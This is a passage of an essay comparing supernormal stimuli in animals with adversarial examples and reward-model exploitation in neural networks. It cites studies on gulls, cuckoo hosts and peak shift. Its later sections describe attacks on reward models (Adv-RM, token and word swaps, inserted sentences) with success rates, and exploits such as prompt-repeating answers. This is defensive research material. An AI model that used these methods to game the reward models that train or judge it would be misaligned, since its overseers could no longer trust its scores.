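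| Euphoric images, chatbots | Perhaps pleasant content | No | Far | A program, using the chatbot's choices | Hardly | Unclear |

In every case where a person did the searching, people can name the exaggerated feature, partly because a person has to decide what to vary before building a dummy. But being able to name the feature doesn't distinguish animals from machines. Monkey neurons respond strongly to changes that people can barely see, and chatbot training, which is a machine search, produces flaws that anyone can notice by reading.

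In the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, researchers have found both simplified objects that strongly excite neurons and tiny image changes that alter neural responses. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) describes how Tanaka and colleagues found the object that most excited a neuron, then simplified it by hand, much as an ethologist makes a cruder dummy. One neuron that responded most to a sketch of a striped cat responded just as strongly to one striped ball on top of another, and simplification often strengthened the response. Guo and colleagues used a gradient search in the same region and report that an alteration of 2.5 on their scale, less than two steps of 255 per pixel value, could completely change which category a site preferred. The search method therefore explains at least part of the difference in how extreme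 inputs look.

Exaggerations that people can name tend to work on more individual animals or models, probably because each one learned or inherited the same response to them. The main exception is small changes to photographs, which often fool many models even though people can't name what they exaggerate.

Whether an error gets corrected depends partly on how much it harms the animal or model that makes it. Pecking at a stick does a chick little harm, so selection against it is weak. Blue cloth treated with insecticide kills flies, so selection could in time weaken their attraction to it. A classifier isn't harmed by its errors, and it improves only if its developers retrain it.

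Distance from the training range is the hardest property to judge, as a made-up example shows.

### One sum, two routes

Suppose a recognition system adds up one visible feature $v$, such as the redness of a bill, and 10,000 faint ones $f_i$ that nobody would notice:

$$S = v + 0.01 \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} f_i$$

In nature, all the features vary independently in bell curves, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

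Making a dummy with $v$ at 5 adds 5 to the score and produces a supernormal stimulus. An attacker can add the same amount by leaving $v$ alone and moving every faint feature by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. The result is an adversarial example that looks like the original.

The two inputs are equally far outside the training range. A value of $v$ as high as 5 would occur naturally about once in 3.5 million examples. The faint features' total contribution also has a standard deviation of 1, because 0.01 × √10,000 is 1, so a rise of 5 in that total is just as rare, even though each faint feature still has an ordinary value. With real photographs, nobody knows the features or their natural variation well enough to do this calculation.

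Which features a search changes depends on its rules. An ethologist can change only $v$. A search that follows the gradient moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it reaches 5 by raising $v$ by 2.5 and each faint feature by 0.025. This is the shortest way to reach 5, by the formula for linear classifiers in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by the same amount, about 0.0495, and gets 99% of the rise from the faint ones.

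A gradient search can also exaggerate things that people can see. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) uses the term "caricatures" for images made by a search that starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever patterns the network already detects in it. With a photograph of a red fox, strengthening the patterns detected by the network's first layers just made the colours more intense. Strengthening those detected by the last layers filled the picture with fox heads, including some in the background.

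The example supports the idea of a shared cause. Selection and training act on natural inputs, where $v$ and the faint total rarely exceed 2 or 3, so nothing has corrected the score at 5, whether $v$ or the faint total leads there.

But the example doesn't explain where the weights come from. A chick probably gives weight to redness because redness marks a parent's bill. A classifier may give weight to faint features because they are real signs of a category, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, or because features interfere with one another, as Gorton and Lewis propose. If interference is the main reason, the same arithmetic produces both responses, but the chick and the classifier acquire their weights for different reasons.

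### How much of the picture an animal can change

Small changes to each feature add up to a large effect only when there are many features. If there are $n$ features and their total contribution has a standard deviation of 1 whatever $n$ is, moving each by 0.05 can raise the total by $0.05\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.3 for a retina of 36 cells and about 19 for a picture with 150,528 values.

An animal trying to look bigger or more attractive can change its body but not the background, and its appearance has to work from many angles and on many observers. Laan and de Polavieja (2018) simulated this situation in *Sensory cheating*. They pasted model birds into natural scenes and trained a network with four convolutional layers to estimate each bird's size. They made 40,000 images, varying the bird's position, tilt and brightness, and trained the network on 35,000 of them. They then changed only the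 bird's body, following the gradient of the estimated size averaged over 128 scenes.

The birds developed stronger edges, darker centres and odd colours that did not occur in the training images. The network rated small, medium and large birds as considerably larger than before, but their order stayed the same. The patterns typically fooled four other networks that the team had trained separately. Laan and de Polavieja suggest that the bright colours of guppies, which evolve where there are few predators, may work partly in this way.

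The simulated patterns resemble a red rod much more than the altered panda. Averaging over many scenes probably helped make them visible, because a faint pattern that works against one background may fail against another. But the search had no limit on how much the body could change, so it might have produced visible patterns anyway. Repeating the search with a strict limit would show whether a body covers enough pixels for an invisible change to work.

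### Curves that rise and curves that fall

The score in the example rises forever, whereas a pigeon's pecking falls off on both sides of its preferred colour. Part of this difference may come from how experimenters vary the stimulus. Ghirlanda and Enquist consider stimuli on a straight line through the unrewarded stimulus $s^-$ and the rewarded one $s^+$:

$$s(x) = x\,s^+ + (1-x)\,s^-$$

At $x = 0$ this is the unrewarded stimulus, at $x = 1$ it is the rewarded one, and larger values go beyond it. In their overlap model, the index of response is then

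$$d(s(x)) = \lVert s^+ - s^- \rVert^2\, x + \text{constant}$$

which always rises with $x$. Making a lamp brighter moves the stimulus along such a line. Changing its colour moves the stimulus along a curve, because each receptor's activity rises and then falls as the wavelength changes, and so the response peaks.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed a handwritten 4 by larger and larger amounts along a straight line through the space of pixel values and found that the scores changed almost linearly. The overlap model would predict the same for an animal.

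Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed an experiment with two white lamps that could test this prediction on animals. For example, an animal might get food when the lamps' brightnesses are 0.3 and 0.7, but not when they are 0.7 and 0.3. A new setting of 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same total light but has an index of 0.32, compared with 0.16 for the rewarded setting. If animals responded more strongly to the new setting, their responses would resemble a classifier's even when total intensity stays constant. If they responded most strongly to settings near the rewarded one, the resemblance would be limited to intensity.

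Real networks are not simple sums either. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the regions within which a network's output is exactly linear. Ordinary pictures and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and the paths between them crossed more regions than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation.

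A network with many linear regions is not exactly linear, but it can still be nearly linear, because the number of regions doesn't measure how sharply the slope changes at each border. A classifier can also be vulnerable without any changes in slope. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s was a weighted sum, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Unlike a weighted sum, a network with hidden units can in principle keep its output constant around each training example while giving different answers to different examples.

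### Are illusions a better match?

Visual illusions might connect the animal and machine cases. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* argues that the similarity between illusions and adversarial examples is more than superficial, partly because researchers can use both to study how a system computes. A forum post, *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, goes further and treats illusions as the classic example of an error on inputs outside the training range.

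A commenter on the post objected that adversarial pictures can produce almost any wrong answer, whereas illusions produce a small set of errors that people can easily interpret. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* similarly argues that an illusion depends on a particular arrangement, such as the viewing angle of a Necker cube (a wire-frame drawing that seems to flip between two orientations), but an adversarial example can start from any image. The paper concludes that no known illusion meets the definition of an adversarial example.

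Known supernormal stimuli are more like illusions in this respect. Ethologists have found a few objects that attract gull chicks, but no way to make an arbitrary object attractive by changing it slightly. In the sum above, the visible route has only one feature to change, while the faint route can use a huge number of different combinations of features. For example, moving only half of the faint features by 0.1 each would also add 5.

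Nobody has used gradient search to find images that change how a gull chick pecks. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that every site in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex has adversarial examples close to any starting image, so a chick's visual system may have them too.

### Looking for peak shift in deep networks

The strong version of the comparison requires responses to rise for the same reason in animals and machines. Peak shift depends on what the learner had to reject, so it predicts that the most effective input for a category will exaggerate whatever separates that category from its closest rival. The shift should be larger when the rival is closer.

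Some small networks fit the first part of this prediction. Santer and colleagues' networks, which had to reject leaves, learned to treat blue without green as a sign of an animal. Kamo's later network responded more strongly to signals further from black, but his bird network showed no shift, which supports Dawkins and Guilford's doubts about such models.

Modern classifiers fit less well. If the classifier for 3s and 7s worked like the overlap model, its weights would look like an average 3 minus an average 7, and an attack would make each 7 look slightly more like a 3. Goodfellow and colleagues found that people could not readily see how the attack pattern related to the two digits. Their method may have hidden some of the relationship, because it used only the sign of each weight and so changed unimportant pixels as much as important ones. Peak shift also fails to predict Hein and colleagues'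 finding that scaling up all the pixel values eventually raises a network's confidence, whatever the network has learned.

A reward model's bias toward long answers would fit peak shift if judges usually preferred the longer answer in each pair. Developers could test this by training a second model on pairs in which the shorter answer won. If peak shift is the cause, this model should give its highest scores to answers shorter than most of the preferred ones, just as rats rewarded for a quieter noise responded more as the noise got quieter. If it still scored long answers higher, the bias would have some other cause. Peak shift does not obviously explain why some gibberish gets high scores.

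There seems to be no published version of Hanson's pigeon experiment on a deep network, although several studies come close.

*Categorical Perception* (2020) used a series of images that changed gradually from a handwritten 4 to a 9. Before training, a network's representations of neighbouring images differed by about the same amount throughout the series. After training, they differed most at the boundary between the two digits. The series covered only the range between the digits, so it cannot show whether the response to a 4 keeps rising when the image is exaggerated beyond a typical 4.

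In one of two studies that used caricatured faces, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018), a face-recognition network grouped pictures of the same person together, with the caricatures at the centre of each person's group. The network evidently still recognized the person, but a picture's position within a group doesn't measure how strongly the network responded to it.

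The other network learned to predict the next frame of a video. *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (2018) reports that training on rotating faces made one type of unit respond much more strongly to caricatures, especially when the training faces varied only half as much as usual. A second type of unit responded less to caricatures after training on the usual range of faces. The network never had to reject a face, so Spence's explanation does not apply.

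*Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022) used clear and camouflaged pictures of animals to measure how a network's generalization fell with distance, and found that the decline tended to be linear. Animals' generalization gradients are curved, and Ghirlanda and Enquist's review found that bell curves fit them best when stimuli differ in arrangement.

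The shape of the gradient matters because Spence's subtraction needs a curve with a rounded top to shift the peak. Suppose excitation is 100 at 550 nm and falls in a straight line to zero over 40 nm. Inhibition is 50 at 570 nm, which cancels the excitation there, and also falls in a straight line to zero over 40 nm. Moving from 550 to 549 nm loses 2.5 units of excitation and removes only 1.25 units of inhibition, so the peak stays at 550. If a deep network's gradients are straight, Spence's account predicts no peak shift in this case.

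A direct test could train copies of a network to give a high score to a rewarded colour and a low score to an unrewarded one, with a different unrewarded colour for each group of copies. Researchers would then compare the raw scores across many colours and repeat the test with brightness. They would need several unrewarded colours because a rising score alone could have other causes. In people, according to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, peak shift emerges when a rule is hard to use. Someone who decides that "greener is better" may choose the greenest colour. A peak that moved further as the unrewarded colour got closer to the rewarded one would be much better evidence of the pigeons' mechanism.

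### Signal, noise or artefact

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that at least some of the patterns adversarial examples exploit may be artefacts. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Researchers had mostly treated the exploited patterns either as noise or as real features of the data.

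An artefact can carry real information. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the drop to estimate the train's speed.

Of Buckner's examples, the Gibbs phenomenon is the closest to machine learning. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots before it settles. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot correctly shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there, so whether to call it an error depends on its use. In a recording of a heartbeat, it could help someone find the phases of each beat, but using its height to set the voltage of a pacemaker could cause a serious mistake.

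Peak shift is a little like this overshoot, because the direction of the shift shows which side the unrewarded colour is on. The mathematics is different, so this is only an analogy.

Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled pictures are Buckner's main evidence that the patterns carry information. He also reports Wallace's objection that the second network had merely picked up, through the labels, what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that this happened but replied that only the features people can't see could have carried that information. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't settle whether those features belong to the objects or come from the way networks process pictures. Buckner suggests checking whether the same features appear in many kinds of network, since a feature found in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one design.

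He also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people cannot see it. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so a patch of plumage that looks dull to an ethologist may be striking to a female of the species. Whether people can name an exaggerated feature therefore depends partly on their own eyesight. Some of the faint patterns in photographs may be as real as the plumage colours.

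### Is a supernormal response a mistake?

A response is an error only by some standard. In one experiment that Buckner describes, face-recognition software identified a woman wearing patterned glasses as a male colleague 88% of the time. The standard there is her actual identity, which the software got wrong. A gull chick that pecks at a rod also makes a mistake, because it gets no food from the rod, though the mistake does the chick little harm.

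Hanson's pigeons are harder to judge, because nothing in their training showed that pecking at 540 nm light would bring no food, so it was a reasonable guess. Staddon's argument supports a similar defence of inherited preferences. A preference for slightly oversized eggs works well where the only other objects are pebbles, and causes a mistake only when someone puts a giant egg beside the nest.

The same defence applies to a classifier that uses faint but real signs, because they help it classify ordinary photographs. It is less convincing for a reward model that gives its highest scores to gibberish. Researchers could try to remove whatever makes the gibberish score well and then check how the model ranks ordinary answers. The high scores would be a by-product of something useful if the rankings got worse, as the preference for large eggs may be, and a defect if the rankings stayed the same.

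The errors also differ in kind. A bird that sits on a plaster egg treats it as an egg, and its mistake is preferring it to a better egg. A classifier that labels a panda a gibbon gets the category wrong. Reward models only rank answers, without sorting them into categories, so their mistakes are more like the bird's.

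## Would a broader range of training examples help?

Spence's subtraction and Staddon's argument about selection both imply that an exaggerated preference can be removed with wrong examples on both sides of the right one, because wrong examples reduce responses only on the side where the animal met them. A bird that only has to avoid small pebbles may keep preferring oversized eggs. The preference should disappear if the bird also loses time to objects that are too large, as Hanson's pigeons wasted pecks on both sides of the rewarded stimulus in his 1961 experiment. The equivalent for a machine is to train it on exaggerated and meaningless inputs as well as ordinary ones, with the right label on each.

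A broader range of training examples can't fix a network without hidden units, because its response can't rise and then fall as tail length increases. Suppose such a network must accept a tail of length 0.6 and reject tails of 0.2 and 1.0. Its score for 0.6 is always the average of its scores for the other two, so if it rejects both of those by scoring them below zero, it also rejects 0.6.

### Magpies and cuckoo eggs

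Some birds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. When a host population starts to encounter foreign eggs, those eggs serve as new training examples, and hosts that make mistakes tend to raise fewer of their own chicks.

Soler, Soler and colleagues, in *Micro-evolutionary change in host response to a brood parasite*, found that magpies in southern Spain threw out more and more of the eggs that great spotted cuckoos laid in their nests. Between 1982 and 1992, the ejection rate in naturally parasitized nests rose by 0.5% a year. In field experiments with model eggs, it rose by 4.7% a year for close imitations and 2.3% a year for poor ones. The rate rose in all three cases, but the speed of the change is very uncertain.

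The opposite happened in England. *Reed warbler hosts fine-tune their defenses to track three decades of cuckoo decline* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that common cuckoos laid in 24% of reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen in 1985 but only 1% in 2012. The warblers' defences, which include mobbing adult cuckoos and rejecting eggs, weakened as the cuckoos became rarer. One reason not to keep up a defence against a rare threat is that the defence can harm the host. *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* notes that hosts sometimes throw out their own eggs by mistake or damage them while removing a foreign one.

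A third case is less clear. People brought village weavers from Africa, where cuckoos parasitize them, to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola as early as the 18th century. The island had no brood parasites until the shiny cowbird arrived in the early 1970s. *The decline of an adaptation* reports an experiment in which the island's weavers accepted both dummy eggs and weaver eggs unlike their own, as if they had lost the defence. Later work found that this was not true across the whole island. *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* reports that in tests from 1999 to 2002, weavers were more likely to reject an egg the more it differed from their own. Cowbirds had been there for nearly thirty years by then, so the weavers may have kept the defence all along or regained it.

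*Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* reports that hosts usually defend themselves less where there are no cuckoos, though some populations without cuckoos still reject many foreign eggs. The differences may come from rapid evolution or from individuals adjusting to the risk they perceive. Either would support the prediction, since an animal's training range includes both its evolutionary history and its own experience.

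But a cuckoo's egg is often a good imitation of the host's egg, not an exaggeration of it. These cases show that animals become more discriminating when mistakes are harmful and common, but not that they lose a preference for exaggerated eggs. To test that, someone would have to offer oversized eggs in a range of sizes to hosts whose parasites lay large eggs and to hosts whose parasites don't.

### One dimension and 150,528

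Along one dimension, two wrong examples, one too small and one too large, are enough to enclose the right answer. A picture with 150,528 values has two such sides for each value, or 301,056 in total. Training examples that change only one value at a time would be nearly useless anyway, because the damage comes from many small changes acting together. If each value can go up or down by a fixed amount, the number of possible combinations has more than 45,000 digits.

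Adding random examples doesn't solve the problem. Zack M. Davis's April 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows why. They trained a network to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones, yet most of what it had learned about the boundary was wrong.

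The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed by a different amount along each axis. Such a network can label a point "outer" when

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 > 1$$

For the network to be right everywhere, every $\alpha_i$ must lie between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. Suppose there are 500 dimensions, and half the $\alpha_i$ are 0.3 and half are 1.3, all outside this range. For a random point on the inner sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1 and are spread fairly evenly over the axes. Their weighted sum is therefore close to the average $\alpha_i$, 0.8, and the network correctly classifies the point as "inner". For a random point on the outer sphere, the weighted sum is about 1.35, which also gives the correct label. Fewer than one random point in a billion would get the wrong label. But a point on the inner sphere that lies exactly on an axis with an $\alpha_i$ of 1.3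 has a weighted sum of 1.3, and the network classifies it as "outer".

Adding more random points to this network's training data would almost never reveal a mistake to correct, but searching the inner sphere for the point with the highest sum would reveal one immediately.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training builds that search into the training itself. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave what became the standard formulation:

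$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $J$ for the loss, and $\delta$ for a change to picture $x$ of size at most $\epsilon$. The inner part finds the change that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture, which keeps its original label $y$. Training alternates between the two throughout, because each weight adjustment changes which $\delta$ is worst.

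To find $\delta$, Madry's team used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds $\epsilon$ after a step, the program moves back to the nearest permitted change before continuing. Training on the resulting examples usually requires a larger network than ordinary training does, because the network has to classify each picture correctly under every permitted change.

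The team attacked a network they had trained in this way on handwritten digits, and the results struck Davis. The network stayed accurate until the changes were fairly large, and by then people could see that the attack had removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Davis adds that some meaningless pixel patterns remained, and that such networks are still vulnerable to some attacks that use more than the gradient or don't use it at all.

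Making a network resistant to adversarial examples can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a made-up example with two categories, one visible feature averages +1 in the first category and −1 in the second. Each of 10,000 faint features averages +0.01 in the first and −0.01 in the second. Within each category, all the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker may shift every feature by 0.02 towards the wrong category.

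| What the classifier adds up | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The visible feature and 0.01 × each faint one | 92% | 49% |
| The visible feature only | 84% | 84% |

Ordinary training would favour the first classifier and adversarial training the second. The second is 8 points less accurate because it ignores the faint features, which are real signs of the category. Similarly, a host bird guarding against cuckoo eggs may throw out one of its own.

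The choice of changes permitted in training also matters. The second classifier resists small shifts in all its inputs, but it would still put anything with a large enough visible feature in the first category. Training it on invisible changes does not prevent errors caused by exaggerated visible features, such as those of the red rod.

### Answers that divide two reward models

The limit $\epsilon$ makes sense for pixels but not for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning. Bukharin and colleagues therefore let the attack write whole answers. Their method, called Adv-RM, trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning to find answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Each answer earns the attacker

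$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $T$ is the target's average score for the original chatbot's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below that average always earns less than one above it. The team put both reward models on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 10, an answer that scores 1 and −3 earns 31 if it clears the threshold, while one that scores 1 with both models earns −9.

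The second model is meant to detect bad answers without a human judge. In a simulation where a large reward model supplied the gold reward, the team tested whether disagreement between two smaller reward models reliably indicated low quality. Disagreement was almost useless for ordinary answers, where its correlation with quality was −0.05, but the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's answers, on which the two models disagreed much more.

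The team then attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model ranked the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but the judge ranked the ordinary one higher.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

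The paper summarizes this as a success rate above 80%, which roughly matches the human judges' ratings, though there were only four judges and they rated 50 samples for each method. The 24% may mean that the attack also fooled the Llama judge, which the researchers suggest is possible with AI judges. Simply training a chatbot too long against the same reward models succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time, according to the human judges.

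Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, which neither Nemotron model was reported to do. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak.

We would expect this from a search for disagreement between models. Earlier, two made-up networks both gave higher scores to longer tails, but only Network A gave higher scores to bright males. If Adv-RM attacked A with B as the second model and $\lambda$ at 10, the brighter male would earn 5 + 10 = 15, and the longer-tailed one 6 − 60 = −54. The method is therefore good at finding a preference that only one model has, but poor at finding an exaggeration that both models score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss bad answers that every reward model scores highly. Length and flattery are likely candidates,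 because so many reward models share those biases.

### A thousand extra pairs

To repair a reward model, the team paired each successful attack with an above-average answer from the original chatbot and marked the attack as rejected. The pairs needed no hand labeling. The team added about 1,000 of them to the original human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

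The repaired reward models also worked better in ordinary chatbot training. With real human comparisons, the chatbot stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with a conventional reward model. In the simulation, the highest quality it reached improved only a little, so the main benefit was that quality didn't collapse afterwards. Answers in the simulation also grew little in length, which is surprising if the attack misses biases that reward models share. Perhaps the two models there differed in how much they rewarded length. Ordinary accuracy, measured on the RewardBench test, rose slightly from 83.3% to 84.0%, but this repair tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU hours.

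Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final chatbot worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too alike, so adding many of them leads to overfitting. They also compared their method with one that adds mismatched answers taken at random from other prompts, which broadens the training range without any search. That method worked well, but chatbot training was much more stable with the answers that the attack had found.

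Two rounds are enough only against the attack the team used in training. In Krakauer and Johnstone's simulations of signalling animals, new biases kept arising as old ones disappeared, and a different search might likewise find new biases in the reward model. A fluent chatbot, for example, would not scramble text the way the search that found high-scoring gibberish did.

### Attacks that the training left out

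Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how well training against one kind of attack protects against others. They studied reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. The attacks on reward models took four forms:

- crude edits, such as swapped letters and repeated words
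- token swaps chosen with the gradient
- word swaps that another language model considers plausible in context
- an unrelated sentence inserted into the answer

For the first three, the program edited a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one, making at most 512 edits. An inserted sentence counted as a success if it raised the preferred answer's score at all.

During training, the team made an altered copy $y'$ of each answer $y$ and added a penalty whenever the copy scored higher than the original:

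$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; R(x,y') - R(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried a version of Madry's method, which makes small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The combined version used that method together with crude edits, gradient swaps and inserted sentences. The table shows how often attacks on the reward models succeeded, with the average number of edits they needed in brackets.

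| Trained against | Crude edits | Gradient swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.3% |
| Crude edits | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.8% |
| Gradient swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.0% |
| Small internal changes | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% |
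| Combination | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of attack partly protects against others. Training against gradient swaps made crude edits less successful, and training against crude edits did the same for gradient swaps. No version was trained on plausible swaps, and none did much to stop them, although they needed up to 70% more edits. Some of those swaps may have improved the rejected answer, in which case a higher score was not a mistake. In one kind of search model, inserted sentences succeeded slightly more often after training against crude edits, at 23% compared with 21%.

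Tamber and colleagues caution that the attacks' high success rates should not be taken as a failure of the training, because they gave the attacker a very large number of attempts. They also stress that no method fully protected against any attack. The combination did little harm to ordinary accuracy. The reward model's average on two benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, and both kinds of search model improved slightly. Earlier attempts to train chatbots to resist attacks had often made them less useful.

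The team then used the reward models to train chatbots. Those trained with the combined version stayed closer to the original chatbot, measured by KL per token. An AI judge compared answers from the 8-billion-parameter chatbots on 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties, it preferred the chatbot trained with the medium-strength combined version 46.3% of the time and the one trained with the conventional reward model 42.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but modest. The researchers interpret the results as less exploitation of the reward model, which is plausible. But they didn't measure quality separately during training, so the results don't show whether quality started to fall later, as it did with Adv-RM.

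### Correction or patch?

These results bear on an older argument about whether adversarial training changes what a network has learned or only covers up the faults already found. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns. He thought a powerful enough search could always find them, and he doubted that more computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to classify every altered picture correctly than to classify most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

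Davis, who says he is not an expert, leans towards Christiano's view. His main evidence is an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who altered photos to change the answers of adversarially trained classifiers, then showed the photos to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The alterations also changed people's answers, while random changes of the same size had no effect. If fooling the network requires fooling a person, the network has presumably learned something close to what people see.

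The changes were as large as 30 on the scale that Guo and colleagues used for monkey neurons. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, so 30 is small, but a change of that size is large enough that pasting in part of the target object would also fool people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial training shifts a network's vulnerabilities towards features people can see, but weaker evidence that people are as easy to fool as classifiers.

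One reply to the essay argued that adversarial training treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on particular features, and that unforeseen attacks still succeed. The commenter also doubted that it could work for a network that judges how good a situation is. The method assumes that a slightly altered picture keeps its label, and it requires a list of the changes an attacker may make. Neither condition holds when the attacker can rearrange the world. The developers could ask people to label each example, but that is slow, and adversarial examples may fool people too.

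Another commenter replied that networks shift from relying on texture to relying on shape as they get larger, without specific fixes. One very large classifier relied on shape for 87% of its decisions, compared with 96% for people. The first commenter suspected that its designers had aimed for this result. A third commenter doubted that a robust classifier is possible for every category, because a tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds.

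If adversarial training corrected what a model has learned, training against one attack should protect against the rest, but if it only patched faults, it should protect only against the attack used in training. Tamber and colleagues' results fall between the two. Training a reward model only on inserted sentences raised the number of crude edits needed to fool it by two-thirds, which patching alone wouldn't explain, yet plausible swaps still succeeded nearly every time.

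Whether broader training helps probably also depends on the cause of the fault. Some adversarial examples are bugs peculiar to one network, like those that Nakkiran (2019) built. In one of his artificial datasets, ordinary networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the network overfitted, so cleaner data might be enough. Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that fixing such bugs can't remove the vulnerability that comes from real signals. To remove that vulnerability, training has to stop the network from using those signals even though they work, as in the example with 10,000 faint features.

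Broader training also requires someone to know the right label. Gibberish is easy to label, so Bukharin and colleagues could safely mark their attacks as the worse answers without asking anyone. Flattery is harder because the judges sometimes prefer it. Collecting more comparisons from the same judges, even on more varied answers, would only teach the reward model to reward flattery more reliably.

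## Would relying on several cues help?

Whether checking several features makes an animal harder to fool depends on how the animal combines them. Ethologists found that in many instinctive responses, each feature adds its own share to the response regardless of the others, a rule they call heterogeneous summation. When cues are additive in this way, a strong one can make up for a weak one. When cues are conjunctive, the animal responds only if all of them are present.

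### Gull eggs judged on points

A herring gull that finds an egg outside its nest rolls it back in. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his colleagues at the University of Groningen used this habit to find out what a gull looks for in an egg. Their work covered twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to *L'univers du goéland argenté*, a French overview. They put dummy eggs of many shapes, sizes and colours in or beside the nests and watched what the gulls did.

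According to a 1984 review of the group's monograph *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, the effects of size, shape, colour and speckling added up. If so, gulls should prefer a large enough dummy to a real egg, even if the dummy has a less attractive colour and no speckles. Gulls also preferred green dummies to ones in the natural brown.

Unlike the review, the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, a short account for the public, says that gulls hardly care about dots or colour, only about shape and size. The review describes the research in more detail, so it is probably more reliable, and the public account may leave out the weaker effects. The public account also says that no gull tried to retrieve a flat egg, but that gulls tried hard to retrieve a big, square one with rounded corners. Perhaps a dummy has to be roughly egg-shaped before its other features count, which would make shape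 partly a conjunctive cue.

Adding up the cues helps the gull. The eggs in one nest mostly look alike, but the last one laid often looks different. A gull that accepted only eggs with both the right colour and the right speckling might abandon one of its own.

### A sum and a minimum

Suppose a bird scores an egg's size, colour and speckling separately, and its own egg scores 1 on each. The table compares three ways to combine the scores. The last column gives the lowest match, where the match for each cue is 1 minus the score's distance from 1.

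| Egg | Size | Colour | Speckling | Sum | Lowest score | Lowest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird's own | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Giant, wrong colour, no speckles | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Somewhat exaggerated in every feature | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

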